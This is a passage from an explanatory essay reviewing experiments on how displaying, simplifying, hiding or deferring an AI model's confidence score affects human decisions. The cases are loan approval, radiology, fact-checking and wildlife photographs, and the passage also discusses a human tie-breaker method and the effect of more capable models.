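The errors at middling scores were also in the direction we would expect from double-counting. Because 66% of applicants repay, a score between 34% and 66% is evidence against an applicant, even when it is above 50%. Specialists who saw such a score approved 52% of these applicants, compared with 59% for specialists who saw only the application. Of the applicants in the first group, 61% repaid. The radiologists made the opposite mistake, possibly for the same reason, since a middling score in their experiment was evidence for disease.

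However, the researchers separately tested how readily each specialist treated overlapping evidence as independent, and the results didn't predict who benefited from the label. A test of automation neglect, the tendency to give a machine's advice too little weight, was a better predictor. Specialists who showed more of this tendency gained more from the label, while the 36 who gave the machine's advice the most weight did at least as well with the exact number as with the label. The label may therefore have worked mainly by getting specialists to use a model they would otherwise have ignored.

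In this experiment, persuading people to follow the model was bound to help, because always following it would have given the right answer 82% of the time, 8 percentage points more than the specialists achieved with the best label. A label like this makes sense where the law or company policy requires a person to decide. Otherwise, the lender would do better to let the model decide alone.

The fact-checkers, who could search the web, gained nothing from a simplified score. Agarwal and colleagues show that this is compatible with the loan result. They calculated that the fact-checkers would agree with the model most often if they saw a two-way label that splits the scores at about 52%, much like the label that worked for loans. But the fact-checkers were often right to disagree when the model was unsure, so the display that maximized agreement didn't maximize correct answers.

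The wording may matter too. The loan specialists saw "Yes" or "No" before the cut-off, which reads like a recommendation, while the fact-checkers' simplified score was shown as a plain number. Neither experiment separates the effect of grouping scores from the effect of seeming to give advice.

### Telling people only that the model is unsure

Hiding the score is most natural in a deferral system, where the model handles the clear cases and passes the others to a person. The designer then has to decide what to tell that person about those cases.

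*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied this with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a photograph contained an animal, which can be hard when the animal is distant or camouflaged. The model deferred on about 1% of the photographs, whose scores fell in a range where people had been more reliable than the model. It was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept, but its best guess was right on only 57.7% of those it deferred.

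The researchers showed 198 people 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the model's guess was right for exactly half. Each person saw 20 with no information about the model, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess ("animal present" or "no animal present"), and 20 with both. The right-hand column below is calculated from the averages Bondi and colleagues report.

| | No guess shown | Guess shown |
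| --- | --- | --- |
| No notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Notice that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but weren't shown its guess. Bondi and colleagues think the notice warned people that the photograph was difficult and made them concentrate, though they didn't measure how long people looked. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs also did better with the notice.

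The model's guess lowered accuracy mainly when it was wrong and came without a warning. People were then right 41.9% of the time, compared with an average of 50.6% under the other three conditions. So the warning that the model was unsure seems to have protected people from its mistakes, and a confidence score should do the same.

Showing the guess without the notice raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. The loss was larger than the gain because the same photographs were hard for both people and the model. Without any help, people's answers matched about 70% of the model's correct guesses, so there were few mistakes left to fix. Their answers matched only 45% of its wrong guesses, so there were more correct answers that seeing the guess could change to wrong ones.

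By these numbers, hiding the guess is worthwhile if fewer than about 63% of guesses are right, assuming the gain from right guesses and the loss from wrong ones stay the same size. In the experiment, half were right, so the gain of 5.1 points and the loss of 8.7 average out to a loss of nearly 2 points. Among all the deferred photographs, 57.7% were right, which would make the loss less than 1 point. A guess from a model that is only slightly unsure may therefore still be worth showing.

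Showing the model's guess moved people's answers towards it on about 12% of trials among those who were less confident in their own answers, compared with 5% among those who were more confident. This supports the idea that people rely on a machine most when they are undecided, although here the model was no more accurate than chance.

The study doesn't directly test the effect of showing a confidence score, because nobody saw one. A guess of "animal present" looks the same whether the model's score is 51% or 65%. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their exact results will carry over to other tasks.

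### Showing the evidence without the verdict

A display can also leave out the model's conclusion but keep what the model found. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this with raters who check whether AI-written statements are factually correct. Some versions of the AI assistant helping them showed its label, confidence and explanation, while others showed only search results and the relevant evidence.

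The raters relied too much on the assistant when they saw its label, confidence and explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only the evidence. Using the AI's confidence to decide whether to take its rating or a person's was more accurate than always using either one.

If raters are counting the same evidence twice, showing them the model's evidence has an advantage over showing its score. A rater who sees the web page behind a verdict can tell whether she has already read it, which she can't learn from "57% likely to be true". But this works only when people can inspect the model's evidence. A model that detects a faint pattern across a whole X-ray may have nothing like a web page to show.

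### Sending each case to the model or to a person

To work out how a hospital should divide its cases, the radiology team compared three arrangements for each range of model scores: the model decides, a radiologist decides without the score, or a radiologist decides with it. They concluded that most cases should go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the score, and few to a radiologist who does. The model is useful in this plan because it takes over cases, rather than because it helps radiologists with the others.

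The team calculated this from the experiment's results and didn't test it. Agarwal and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later pointed out a weakness in this kind of calculation. It assumes that people who receive only some of the cases will judge them the same way as when they received all of them.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with their fact-checkers. Suppose the model automatically classifies every statement with a score above 58% as true, and people judge the rest without seeing a score. Anyone who understands this arrangement knows that the remaining statements are more likely to be false than usual. The researchers predict that people would judge about 65.3% of these statements correctly, compared with 61.2% if the calculation ignores this change in what people know.

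Radiologists who receive only the cases that the model found difficult might make good use of that fact, or they might recommend far too many follow-ups. The radiology experiment can't show which would happen, because the radiologists who worked without the score saw an ordinary mix of clear and unclear cases.

### Asking a second person to break ties

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes having the person and the model each answer every case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides.

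The researchers simulated the tie-breaker method with 10 existing datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. The datasets contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, some of whom had worked alone and some with a model's advice. In all 10, the tie-breaker method was more accurate than giving people advice, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of the gain comes from using more human judgement.

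Asking a second person worked mainly because people given the model's advice are reluctant to change their minds. When the model was right and disagreed with them, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the model 71% of the time. But the second person rejected only 47% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 80% for people given advice.

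The tie-breaker method was about 10 points better than advice when the model was right and 12 points worse when it was wrong. The model was right 77% of the time overall, so the gains outweighed the losses. If the same effects held on cases where the model was right only half the time, the method would be slightly worse than advice. It would be better than advice once the model was right a little more than 53% of the time.

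A formula that Berger and colleagues use makes the problem with borderline cases clearer. If everyone's mistakes are independent, the method gives a correct answer in three situations: the first person and the model are both right, the first person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, or the model is right and the tie-breaker agrees. With h for each person's accuracy and m for the model's, the total is

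accuracy = h × m + h × (1 − m) × h + (1 − h) × m × h

The table applies this to people who are right 70% of the time.

| Model's accuracy on such cases | One person alone | Tie-breaker method | Cases that need a second person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% | 74% | 46% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 42% |
| 90% | 70% | 87% | 34% |

When the model's answer is no better than a coin toss, the method is exactly as accurate as one person alone, even though it calls in a second person half the time. When the model's answer is 90% likely to be right, the method is less accurate than the model alone. It is most useful between these extremes, where the person and the model are about equally accurate. A hospital with a calibrated score could therefore use tie-breakers for moderately uncertain cases and give the most uncertain ones to people from the start.

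Real mistakes are not independent, so the benefits are likely to be smaller than those in the table. Across the five datasets in which the same people worked both with and without advice, the method beat advice by 8 points for people with the lowest unaided accuracy and by 1.9 points for those with the highest.

### The case for keeping the number

Hiding and simplifying the score both make it harder for people to use what they know. In the earlier example, the right cut-off on the model's score was much lower for patients with a cough than for those without one. A label based on a single cut-off can't account for that difference. With the exact score, a radiologist who knows whether a patient has a cough can in principle make the right decision in both cases.

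Borderline scores are also hard to hide completely. Suppose a hospital shows radiologists every score except those between 20% and 60%. A radiologist can then read a blank as "between 20% and 60%". If the hidden scores average 35% and the base rate is 14.7%, the odds of disease given a blank are about 3 times the base-rate odds. She can count that evidence twice, just as she could with a displayed 35%. To prevent this, the hospital would have to hide the clear scores too and lose their benefit.

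Agarwal and colleagues describe when hiding middling scores would improve accuracy. Suppose people are right 62% of the time when they see a score of 40% or 60%, but 68% of the time when they see 50%, because they try much harder when the score favours neither answer. Replacing the scores of 40% and 60% with their average of 50% would then raise accuracy on those cases from 62% to 68%. This works only if accuracy peaks in the middle of the range. The fact-checkers' accuracy was lowest there and rose towards both ends, so on this reasoning the best policy was to show the exact score on every case that a person decides.

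That reasoning holds only if the average of the possible scores is all that matters, which isn't true when people and the model share most of their evidence. In an extreme example from Agarwal and colleagues, a person sees exactly what the model sees. A score of 50% then means that the evidence favors neither answer, and she will be right half the time. If she is told instead that the score is either 0% or 100%, with equal chances, the average is the same, but she can tell from her own evidence which score it is and will always be right. Radiologists who look at the same image as the model are closer to this situation than fact-checkers are. The case for showing everything is therefore strongest where people are least likely to double-count evidence.

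Even the fact-checkers did not detectably benefit from seeing the exact score on uncertain statements. The main argument for keeping the score in those cases is that it did no measurable harm and leaves people free to use what they know.

Agarwal and colleagues also considered keeping the score but exaggerating it. They calculated that, if people took the displayed scores at face value, the best distortion would show every score of 75% or more as 100% and every score of 32% or less as 0%. The predicted accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 73.5% for undistorted scores. But once people had learned what the displayed scores meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because the distortion had removed information without correcting how people used it.

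### What a better model changes

Borderline cases become rarer as models improve. To estimate how much this matters, Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was among the most capable in mid-2026, score 5,000 of their statements with access to web search. It classified 86.4% of them correctly, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o in the original experiment. The researchers then combined the new scores with their earlier findings on how accurate people are at each score.

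With GPT-4o, the best arrangement sent 45.5% of statements to people and was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the model alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, that arrangement would send only 13.9% to people and gain 0.4 points. Most of the statements still sent to people have scores near the edge of the uncertain range, where people are barely more accurate than the model. If people made every decision and saw GPT-5.6 Sol's score, accuracy would be 83.0%, which is 3.4 points lower than the model alone.

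The new model is probably better than its measured performance here. The researchers checked 20 statements on which the model and the database disagreed, and the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

The estimate may also overstate how accurate people would be. It assumes they would do as well on statements that GPT-5.6 Sol scores at 50% as they did on statements that GPT-4o scored at 50%. But the fact-checkers could search the web when GPT-4o couldn't, and GPT-5.6 Sol has already searched it. The statements it still scores near 50% are likely to be hard for people too, and what people find online is more likely to be evidence the model has already used. Fact-checkers who saw its scores would be in a position more like the radiologists'.
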